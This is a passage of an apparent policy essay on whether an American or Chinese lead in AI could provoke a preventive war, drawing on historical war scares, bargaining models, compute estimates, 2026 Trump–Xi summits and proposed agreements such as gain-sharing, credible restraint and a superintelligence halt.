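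The Advisory Board thought the fear was genuine. Before 1980, Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be ready to launch within four hours, but by the mid-1980s they could be ready within 20 minutes. In November 1983, while NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Soviet military doctrine also favoured striking first if a nuclear attack looked imminent, so a mistaken warning could have been disastrous.

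It is much less certain how close the scores brought anyone to war. The Board found no sign that VRYAN was tied to military plans, and said the program's influence on the Politburo was unclear. One passage mentions a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words before it, so readers can't tell whose view this was or how firmly anyone held it.

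Other American officials doubted that the fear was real. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that some leaders may have been "rattling their pots and pans" to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Western Europe. The CIA historian Ben Fischer, in *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, asks whether the episode was real fear, a scare tactic or a false alarm. Probably some Soviet officials were frightened and others made use of the fear. The changes that Moscow kept secret are the hardest to explain as propaganda, because propaganda has to reach an audience.

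Nuclear weapons made war almost unthinkable, but they also gave a declining state a reason to panic. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. The Board estimated that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans called for. That was still more than a thousand warheads, enough to destroy the United States as a functioning country. The arsenal was probably good enough to deter an attack, but some officials still worried.

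Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, chose to reduce the burden of competing with the United States. He signed a treaty with the United States in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The Soviet Union broke up two years later, having lost its allies and its ideology. It still held tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but it never attacked the country that had outcompeted it.

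### Outgrown or cut off?

The four cases differ in whether the declining state was losing ground while trade continued or had lost access to something it needed. A leader can outgrow its rival without taking anything from it, but cutting off something the rival needs makes it worse off at once.

| | Pressure on the declining state | How long it thought it had | Nuclear weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
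| Britain, around 1900 | Outgrown, with trade continuing | No particular deadline | None | Concessions |
| Germany, 1914 | Outgrown by a neighbour that was arming | About three years | None | War |
| Japan, 1941 | Cut off from oil and outbuilt at sea | Eighteen months to two years | None | War |
| Soviet Union, 1980s | Outgrown, with long-standing limits on Western technology | Disputed inside the government | Both sides | Retrenchment |

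The distinction helps, but Germany doesn't fit it. Whether a state faced a deadline separates the wars from the peaceful cases better. Germany's generals thought their war plan would become unworkable around 1917, and Japan's navy could calculate when it would run out of fuel. Britain faced no year after which resistance would suddenly become impossible. The embargo may have been so dangerous mainly because it gave Japan a deadline. Four cases can't prove this, since they differ in many other ways, but it agrees with the bargaining models, in which a sudden fall in power is more likely to cause war than a slow one.

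The distinction still matters for AI because Davidson's route to economic dominance seems to require cutting rivals off, which, judging by this record, is the more dangerous kind of pressure.

The danger of an embargo depends on what the leader withholds. A ban on selling advanced chips is less threatening than the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, because the rival can keep using the chips it already has. A closer precedent is CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from about 1950. Moscow resented the restrictions but tolerated them for four decades, stealing what technology it could. But it had never built its economy on American computers, and its technology gap widened slowly. If growth sped up the way Davidson imagines, a rival might calculate that even a two-year delay would leave it permanently behind. A chip ban would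 then give the rival a deadline to act, as the oil embargo did.

Withdrawing a service that the rival already relies on looks much more like the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. But Japan could fight for over a year on stored oil, and cloud computing can't be stored. A rival whose power grid ran on the leader's servers would have little time to prepare an attack after a cut-off, and its armed forces might be weakened too. If it intended to fight, it would do better to attack before the cut-off, on suspicion alone. It might equally decide that it was too late to fight.

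Japan also had oil fields within reach that it could try to seize. A rival could perhaps seize a chip factory near its borders, but the factory would need foreign machines, materials and engineers, and might not survive the battle. A state has less reason to attack if winning wouldn't give it what it lacks.

### Distance, arsenals and suspicion

Russia could invade Germany by land far more easily than the United States could invade Britain across an ocean. Distance would matter less between AI powers, since software, money and missiles cross oceans quickly. But distance would still make an invasion unlikely, so a rival on another continent might have less reason than Germany did to treat the leader's growth as a threat to its territory.

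Nuclear weapons are the other obvious difference between the world wars and the Cold War. But one peaceful collapse is weak evidence that a nuclear-armed rival would give way as Gorbachev did, particularly since the Soviet Union happened to get a leader who wanted better relations. The Advisory Board warned against assuming that the next leaders in the Kremlin would see American intentions the same way.

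A declining state's beliefs about the leader's intentions depend partly on what it can see. Debs and Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, argue that peace holds if a state's military investments are fully visible, because the state knows that a large and sudden build-up would provoke an attack and so doesn't start arming. If it might be able to arm in secret, its adversaries may attack on suspicion, sometimes when it wasn't arming at all.

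AI research is closer to the second situation, since a rival can count data centres but can't easily tell what they are for. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit an innocent target. A leader that could show its rival what its largest computers were doing might therefore be safer than one that only promised to stay peaceful. With AI, though, the leader's civilian growth alone might alarm its rival, even when the rival can see that it is civilian.

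### How voters respond to election interference

None of the four cases is mainly about influence operations, but survey experiments give some evidence of how a public would want its government to respond to them. The most useful is in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020).

Tomz and Weeks asked Americans to imagine the 2024 presidential election, then still in the future, and randomly varied what a foreign country did. The country was China, Pakistan or Turkey. It favoured a Democrat in some versions and a Republican in others, and the candidate it favoured always won.

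| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Stay out | A rumour of foreign interference was false |
| Endorsement | The country said publicly which candidate it preferred |
| Threat | It also said it would rethink its economic and military ties with the United States if the other candidate won |
| Operation | Its agents gave $50 million to a campaign, spread embarrassing lies, spread embarrassing truths, or hacked voting machines to add votes |

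In the operation group, Tomz and Weeks also varied how certain it was who was responsible, from 50 percent to 100 percent. With four operations, four levels of certainty, three countries and two parties, there were 96 versions of the story. Participants said whether they would support or oppose cutting diplomatic relations, imposing economic sanctions, threatening force, and launching a military strike.

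Even mild interference divided Americans by party. They were more likely to condemn it, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the foreign country had helped the other party. But they rejected a military response even when their own party was the target. Tomz and Weeks conclude that a state can use interference to divide and weaken an adversary without provoking the demands for retaliation that a military attack usually would.

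This suggests that influence is the form of non-military gain least likely to start a war, at least against a democracy. Part of the reason is that those who won an election with the help of interference have little wish to hear that the result was illegitimate, let alone to fight over it. The finding also fits the restraint that Kreps and Schneider found in Americans' responses to cyberattacks.

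The scenarios, though, described foreign interference in a single election in the world's most powerful country. A voter who tolerates one foreign campaign might feel differently about a tenth, or about a rival that chose the government every time. Tomz and Weeks also didn't ask about a foreign country that outgrew the American economy or shut down American hospitals, so their results don't cover the other two routes.

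### From public opinion to government decisions

Elected politicians seem to pay attention to what the public wants. Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo ran experiments with members of the Israeli parliament and found that members were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it. The American response to Russian interference in the 2016 election also looks much like what the survey participants wanted. President Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. In 2018 the American military disrupted the internet access of a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. No senior official proposed bombing the company, but Russia's nuclear weapons would have discouraged a strike whatever the public thought.

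Public opinion is a weaker guide to the decisions that would matter most here, because a few leaders can make them. A handful of men took Germany and Japan to war, and only a few members of the Soviet Politburo took part in its security discussions in the early 1980s. Germany's chancellor worried about public support in 1914, so he arranged for Russia to look guilty. A government that has decided its time is running out can try the same, and a cut-off or a blackout would make that easier than a foreign chatbot would.

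## How the United States and China regard each other's AI lead

The United States and China are the two states most likely to need a no-attack pact over AI. Each objects to the idea of the other dominating the technology and is preparing to resist it. But the best-known official texts on both sides stop well short of treating the other's lead as grounds for war.

### Who is ahead, and in what

At the end of 2026, the best American AI models were probably some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the Beijing company Moonshot released one, Kimi K3, some Americans feared their country was losing the race, but Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* pointed out that Moonshot didn't claim to have reached the frontier. Neither government can measure the gap exactly, because companies in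 both countries keep some of their work secret.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch, a research group that bases such estimates on satellite images and company disclosures, calculated in November 2026 that Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, 18 percent of the roughly 946 megawatts at Colossus 2, so it provides less than half as much computing per megawatt.

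China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is expected to grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, these estimates imply that Nvidia will produce roughly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output.

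China looks much stronger outside the data centre. It produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024 and about 34,000 in American ones. It is less clear which country has adopted AI software more widely. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans and 16 percent of working-age Chinese people were using generative AI in late 2025, but it relied on data from its own products, which may miss many users of Chinese services.

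Factories matter because a country following Davidson's path to outgrowing the rest of the world would need robots to do the physical work. The United States might design the best AI systems while China builds most of the robots those systems control. Each government could then conclude that it was falling behind, so a pact would have to reassure both.

### What could lead either side to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios to consider whether the race for AGI could lead a state to start a war. They concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms, and that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one.

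Writers on MAIM mostly expect the state that is behind to sabotage the leader. In the case Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, the possible attacker already has AGI and sees a second country about to get it. A no-attack pact would then restrain the leader at least as much as the rival, which gives the rival a better reason to sign than just gaining time.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed it in his newsletter. The framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

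- what kind of shift in power the attacker expects
- how effective an attack would be
- how much it would cost
- whether the attacker thinks conflict with the other state is inevitable

"Conflict" here includes excessive demands a rival might make once it is stronger, so it covers some of what a state might fear from non-military dominance. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first.

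China's leaders may expect a smaller shift in power from an AI lead than American leaders do. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If China's leaders share those doubts, they have less reason to attack, but they could change their minds quickly. Delaney expects them to watch American projects closely and thinks American companies probably can't keep their technical progress secret.

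An attack would also probably set back Chinese AI for longer than it would American AI. Huawei would need much longer to replace destroyed chips at Horinger than Nvidia would need to replace the same amount of American computing power. The United States would have fewer targets to hit, so Mazarr's doubts about such attacks apply somewhat less to an American one. This fits the finding that the leading state is more likely to attack. But China's engineers, and probably its models, would survive.

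Either country would risk nuclear retaliation if it attacked the other, which is probably the best reason to accept that the overall risk of an attack is low. Whether either government thinks conflict is inevitable depends heavily on Taiwan, which China claims and the United States helps to arm.

Most of these variables look less dangerous if the expected gains are economic:

| Variable | If leaders expect a military breakthrough | If leaders expect economic gains |
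|---|---|---|
| Shift in power | It may be sudden and hard to reverse | It may be slow, and copying may undo it |
| Effectiveness of an attack | The attacker has to stop one project | The attacker has to damage a whole economy's use of AI |
| Cost of an attack | Possible nuclear retaliation | Possible nuclear retaliation, and the loss of a rich trading partner |
| Expected conflict | Conquest or a disarming strike | Demands over trade, technology and policy |

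The effectiveness of an attack probably changes most. A state might delay one secret project by wrecking its largest data centre, but bombing couldn't eliminate a rival's lead across thousands of hospitals, factories and software companies. The speed of the shift matters too. According to Clark's summary of the research, slow diffusion lowers the risk because governments think they have time to catch up. This reassurance would disappear if growth became explosive, since a government might reasonably expect an economy doubling every year to produce decisive weapons as well.

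Clark notes that advisers normally want government leaders to understand what AI might do, but leaders who expect it to transform the balance of power are also more likely to consider an attack. Keeping leaders ignorant doesn't seem a good answer. The research instead suggests, as Mazarr does, dispersing and protecting data centres to make attacks less worthwhile.

### What Americans say about a lead

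In January 2026, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* considered the possibility of runaway growth, asking whether AI could separate rich and poor economies as the Industrial Revolution did. It called the future impact uncertain and concentrated on current measures such as investment, performance and adoption. But it also described the administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance" and seeking global dominance through technology exports.

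Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the period when Europe's industrial economies pulled away from China's and the rest of the world's. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, China's share of world output fell from about a third in 1820 to about a twentieth in 1950. China also suffered military defeats in this period, beginning when Britain attacked it in the First Opium War of 1839–42. Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, still repeat the saying that a country that falls behind will take a beating.

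A Chinese official could therefore read a forecast of economic divergence as a warning of military danger, even if the Americans who wrote it were thinking only of growth rates. A no-attack pact would address that fear directly if China believed a far stronger United States would keep it.

It is also unclear what American officials mean by "dominance". In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In such documents the word often seems to mean selling the best products and setting technical standards, which is much less than being able to overrule another government. But foreign customers could become dependent on American AI whatever the intention, and Chinese planners can't assume that a future president would never exploit that dependence.

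The United States also objects to what China does. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Trump still went to Beijing in May, landing two days after federal prosecutors made public a case against a Californian mayor they accused of working illegally for China.

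The most detailed argument against letting China lead comes from outside the government, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He warns that the Chinese Communist Party could combine powerful AI with the surveillance state it already runs. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect other countries, because a state might use surveillance and propaganda to take control of those countries without any clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. As in Schelling's problem of small steps, the United States might fail to react in time.

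Amodei's remedy is to stop selling China chips and the machines that make them, so his essay supports preparing to resist Chinese dominance but does not make a case for war. His company, Anthropic, would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

American policy on the use of force is mostly about responding to attacks. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear attacks on American infrastructure. A Chinese cyberattack that cut off power to much of the country might qualify, but a better Chinese model or a faster-growing Chinese economy would not. CNAS's recommendation that officials rehearse ways to keep China from reaching AGI comes closer to planning a preventive attack, but CNAS does not set policy.

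### What China objects to and how it prepares

The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, contains objections relevant to all three routes to non-military dominance. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion and interfere in other countries' internal affairs, which covers influence operations. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", and forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. Those two objections apply to infrastructure capture and to the kind of bloc that Davidson thinks might outgrow everyone else.

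Other official statements are blunter. In February 2023 China's foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which accused the United States of technological, military and economic hegemony. The following month Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. His public tone on AI has since been warmer. Transformer reports that Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference by presenting China as a collaborative partner to other nations and defending its open-source strategy.

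In September 2026 Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that China "will never allow" any country to dominate AI. The remark shows how strongly some Chinese commentators feel, but Gao doesn't speak for the government. "Never allow" could mean anything from spending more on chips to going to war.

China's preparations are easier to identify. Its 2015 National Security Law requires the state to guard against foreign infiltration and subversion, develop strategic technologies under its own control, and keep core network technology and critical infrastructure "secure and controllable". These duties closely match the dangers of influence operations and infrastructure capture, and the state can fulfil them at home without attacking anyone.

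Nvidia's H200 is much better than any chip Huawei can make in quantity. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that importing three million of them in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Yet Chinese companies have placed few orders, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If he is right about the reason, China is accepting slower AI progress now to avoid a dependence that the United States could exploit later.

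China also has a chokepoint, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and many weapons. In 2025 it introduced export controls on them, and in October it announced much wider ones, which it suspended for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Because China can threaten the leader's factories, it has more options between complaint and war than the rival in the fifteen-year scenario, which had become dependent without gaining any such leverage.

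### Does any Chinese text make dominance a ground for war?

China's National Defence Law probably comes closest to treating a rival's non-military AI dominance as grounds for war. Since a revision took effect in January 2021, the law has provided for full or partial mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are threatened. The revision added "development interests" to that provision, and the phrase has no precise definition. If a Chinese government wanted to mobilise over a chip embargo or a foreign cloud provider cutting off service, it could plausibly claim that its development interests were under threat.

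Still, mobilising is not attacking, and the law does not mention AI or a foreign country's growth. Other Chinese texts suggest restraint. When the national legislature is not in session, Article 67 of the constitution allows its standing committee to proclaim a state of war only after an armed attack on China or to fulfil a treaty on common defence against aggression. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it kept that promise, it would not start a nuclear war over economic losses.

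None of these texts treats another country's lead in AI as grounds for war. This is only modest evidence about what China would do, because governments rarely publish their reasons for a preventive war before starting one. In 1914, for example, Germany was worried about Russia's railways, but no German law made them grounds for war.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, so a Chinese blockade of the island could slow American AI without an attack on American territory. Beijing would describe the blockade as a domestic matter. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. If a US–China pact covered only attacks on each other, China could argue that the blockade didn't break it. Outsiders might never learn whether AI had been the real motive, just as they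 can't be sure how much the Megarian Decree mattered to Sparta.

A blockade would also end China's trade with much of the world and might start the war with the United States that the pact was meant to prevent. The United States would become less vulnerable as chip factories opened in Arizona. But negotiators who worry about preventive attacks on AI would have to consider Taiwan as well as data centres.

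### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi held three summits between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they endorsed "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In a commentary from its AI governance institute, Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments.

The two governments made more specific commitments in Washington in September. The White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed a channel for handling AI-related incidents and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

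Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what counts as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American officials had proposed alerts before the summit for AI incidents that threatened national security. Stan also quotes Kratsios's warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which suggests that the administration would resist anything resembling international control of AI.

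Accounts of the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The official Chinese accounts don't mention this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), a fuller account in Chinese, adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on superintelligence, agriculture and energy.

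The two versions are compatible, since human control of AI would presumably include control of military AI. But Bessent described a specific military commitment, while China published a general principle. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the commitment would work. An agreement of this kind has some precedent, since Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

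Even a well-drafted version of Bessent's commitment would not stop a preventive war, because it concerns who decides to attack, and human leaders can choose a preventive war themselves. It could still make an accidental war less likely.

The reported commitments also do not cover sabotage. The incident channel might still help. If a large Chinese data centre failed and Chinese officials suspected an American cyberattack, they could use the channel to ask the United States before retaliating. But they would have to decide whether to believe the answer, and a government that had carried out the sabotage would have a strong reason to deny it.

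The two leaders also did not agree to limit their pursuit of dominance. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

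Xi met Trump anyway, and the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the chip restrictions to test the détente. So far China has responded to American efforts to stay ahead by objecting, finding substitutes and imposing controls of its own, while continuing to negotiate. But it still has reason to hope it can catch up, so its restraint now is weak evidence of how it would behave if its leaders lost that hope.

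## Agreements that might survive an uneven AI race

A no-attack pact alone leaves the leader free to become dominant, and a rival that sees this coming may break the pact while it still has some chance of winning a war. Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of which assume that the United States is the leader and China the rival. But either government might want these remedies before it knows who will win the AI race.

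### Forbidding more than attack

The most obvious remedy is a wider ban, in which the two governments could also promise not to use trade or computing to extract political concessions, not to run covert influence campaigns in each other's countries, and not to take control of systems the other depends on. The Budapest Memorandum already contains a promise against economic coercion. In Long and colleagues' data, a promise not to interfere in a partner's domestic affairs was one of three promises that together were associated with a much longer peace. If the rival believed such promises, it would have less to fear from waiting.

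Agreements on AI would be hard to check. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but military and civilian AI are often the same systems. Inspecting a data centre closely enough to know what it was doing would reveal many of its owner's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by giving it different hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to keep their access to lucrative markets.

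This could show the rival that the leader's hospital software was only hospital software. But in the fifteen-year scenario the rival has come to depend on that software, so the cartel would reassure the rival about missiles without reducing its dependence. James Fearon, in the same collection, expects international cooperation against propaganda and subversion to be even harder than cooperation against AI-designed weapons, which all governments have reason to fear.

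Vague duties also produce false accusations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader runs a covert influence campaign in one year out of ten. The rival's intelligence services detect 60 percent of the campaigns, but they also report a campaign in 20 percent of the years when there is none. Over a century they would make 6 correct accusations and 18 wrong ones. Even a leader that never cheated would have a 96 percent chance of being accused at least once in fifteen years. Such accusations would soon give a rival government that wanted war a pretext, and might convince even a government that wanted peace that the leader was cheating.

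A ban on attack alone avoids most of these accusations but leaves all three routes to dominance open. Negotiators could partly solve this problem by writing rules about acts that both sides can see. For example, the pact could require two years' notice before a supplier withdraws computing from the other country's hospitals, banks or power grid. Both governments would know about a breach within hours. The pact could add that a breach justifies economic retaliation but never force, much as the 1933 London convention listed excuses for aggression that its signatories would not accept.

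Giving notice is also risky, because a rival that learned it would lose its computing in two years would have about as long to act as Japan had before its stored oil ran out. But Japan had no other supplier of oil on that scale, whereas a rival may be able to move a hospital to another cloud provider in two years.

None of these clauses would slow the leader's growth, and no government is likely to sign a promise to stay poor.

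### Sharing the gains before anyone has won

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that any agreement between governments to share power after AGI has to come before AI progress becomes explosive. One reason is that nobody yet knows who will win the race, so every government has some incentive to insure against losing.

A guaranteed 20 percent of the future and a 20 percent chance of getting all of it are equal on average, but few governments would think them equally good. The first fifth of a vastly larger economy might pay for a country's security, health care and pensions, while the last fifth would add much less.

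Suppose a government values a share s of the future at √s. The guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble, a 20 percent chance of everything, is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The government would accept as little as 4 percent instead of the gamble, because √0.04 is also 0.2. By the same reasoning, a competitor with the other 80 percent chance would accept as little as 64 percent. Both sides would therefore accept any deal that gives the weaker side between 4 and 36 percent.

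| Weaker side's chance of winning the race | Guaranteed shares for it that both sides prefer to racing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 20% | 4% to 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% to 9.75% |
| 0% | None |

The range of acceptable agreements shrinks as the outcome of the race becomes clearer, and once the leader is sure of winning, it no longer has this reason to share. The argument also assumes that governments mainly want to be rich and safe. If they cared most about coming first, both might prefer to gamble on the race.

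A share that reflects the rival's chances in the race may still be too small to prevent a war. In the earlier model, a rival with an even chance of winning a war, and wartime losses of 0.1 a year, valued an attack at 4. If the leader conceded everything in dispute this year and guaranteed the rival a fifth of it in every later year, waiting would be worth 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The rival would need at least a third to make waiting as good as attacking. If its losses were 0.3 a year, an attack would be worth only 2, and a fifth would be enough. A state with weak AI companies and a strong arsenal may therefore demand more than its prospects in AI seem to justify.

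Sharing would be expensive for the leader but perhaps not ruinous. In the scenario's fifteenth year, the leader would have to hand over about 19 percent of its output to keep the rival at 20 percent of world output. It would still have 23 times as much as when it signed, compared with 28 times if it shared nothing. By comparison, most rich countries miss the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid.

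The rival could easily check whether the money had arrived, but the commitment problem would remain. The rival would be safer with assets that it received early and kept at home. The leader's government could confiscate foreign-owned shares in its AI companies, but it couldn't easily take back chips in the rival's own data centres or model weights the rival had already copied. But the rival could use those assets to build weapons or to race harder.

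### Making the leader's restraint believable

The leading country could also try to convince its rival that it won't abuse the power it gains. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might credibly promise not to "trample" other countries, which the paper defines as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival.

They see two main difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The leading country's intentions may also change, because new people take office and power can change those who hold it.

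In their model, the leader gains V from trampling its rival but pays a penalty m for breaking its word. An aggressive leader holds back only if

m ≥ V

If V is 100, losing a reputation worth 5 won't stop a state from breaking its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them.

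Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help either. A leader that has already spent 50 ends up with −50 if it holds back and 100 − 50 = 50 if it tramples, so it still tramples. A leader that intends to trample may even spend more willingly than a peaceful one, because it has more to gain from avoiding an early attack. If the penalty for trampling is large enough, the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces, because both kinds will hold back.

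Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could create such a penalty by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States trampled anyone. Money held by a third party would have to be returned at some point, but the chips could stay abroad indefinitely and still be useful. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a leader strong enough to trample its rival might also be able to seize them.

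Other mechanisms would make a first strike impossible or self-defeating. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Automatic degradation would shut down some of the leader's own military data centres if sensors detected that it had struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a milder automatic penalty, in which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

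Each side would have an incentive to fool the sensors. A missile that refuses to cross a certain border would be simpler to build than one that can judge who started a war, but the rival would still need to know that the leader had no unrestricted missiles. Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

The measures available now are weaker. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, and close the exceptions that let them withhold news of covert operations. Rivals can read a new law, but they can't easily confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that no secret model exists. Some measures might alarm rivals, who could take rules about AI-designed weapons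 as a sign that such weapons are coming.

Patell and Guest think modest measures may be enough if the rival is unsure how much danger it faces. The rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone.

In the earlier example of an uncertain decline, the rival attacked if it thought the chance of losing everything was above one in six, or about 17 percent. If it gives each of these three steps a 60 percent chance, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, and it attacks. If it lowers only the last step to 40 percent because of the leader's laws and promises, the overall chance drops to about 14 percent, and it waits. If the rival expects to catch up, the reassurance doesn't have to last forever.

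But this kind of restraint rules out only threats to a country's survival. The United States could peacefully outgrow everyone else without breaking its promise, and Patell and Guest mention this path as a more attractive alternative to global tyranny. The rival would still end up with less than 5 percent of world output, but it might accept that more readily if it no longer feared for its existence.

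### Stopping the race

Another approach is to prevent the shift in power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They think a halt would also reduce the danger of war.

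The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach the banned level, but about two weeks to reach the monitored one.

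Limiting computing power isn't enough, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the limit could match one that had previously needed 81 times as much computing. The draft therefore restricts research too. Officials would interview scientists and keep track of where they worked, but a few people with ordinary computers might still develop a new approach without anyone noticing.

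A government could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, which would have to open within 24 hours of an executive council's approval. But the council must approve by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft also lets both countries rely on their own intelligence services.

If the halt held, it would probably do more than any other proposal to remove the rival's reason to attack. In the bargaining model, the rival attacks because it expects a sudden decline, and runaway leads were rare without self-improving AI in Sytsma's simulations. But countries could keep using the AI they already had, and the United States has far more chips to run it on. That advantage might be enough to keep its economy growing faster and its customers dependent.

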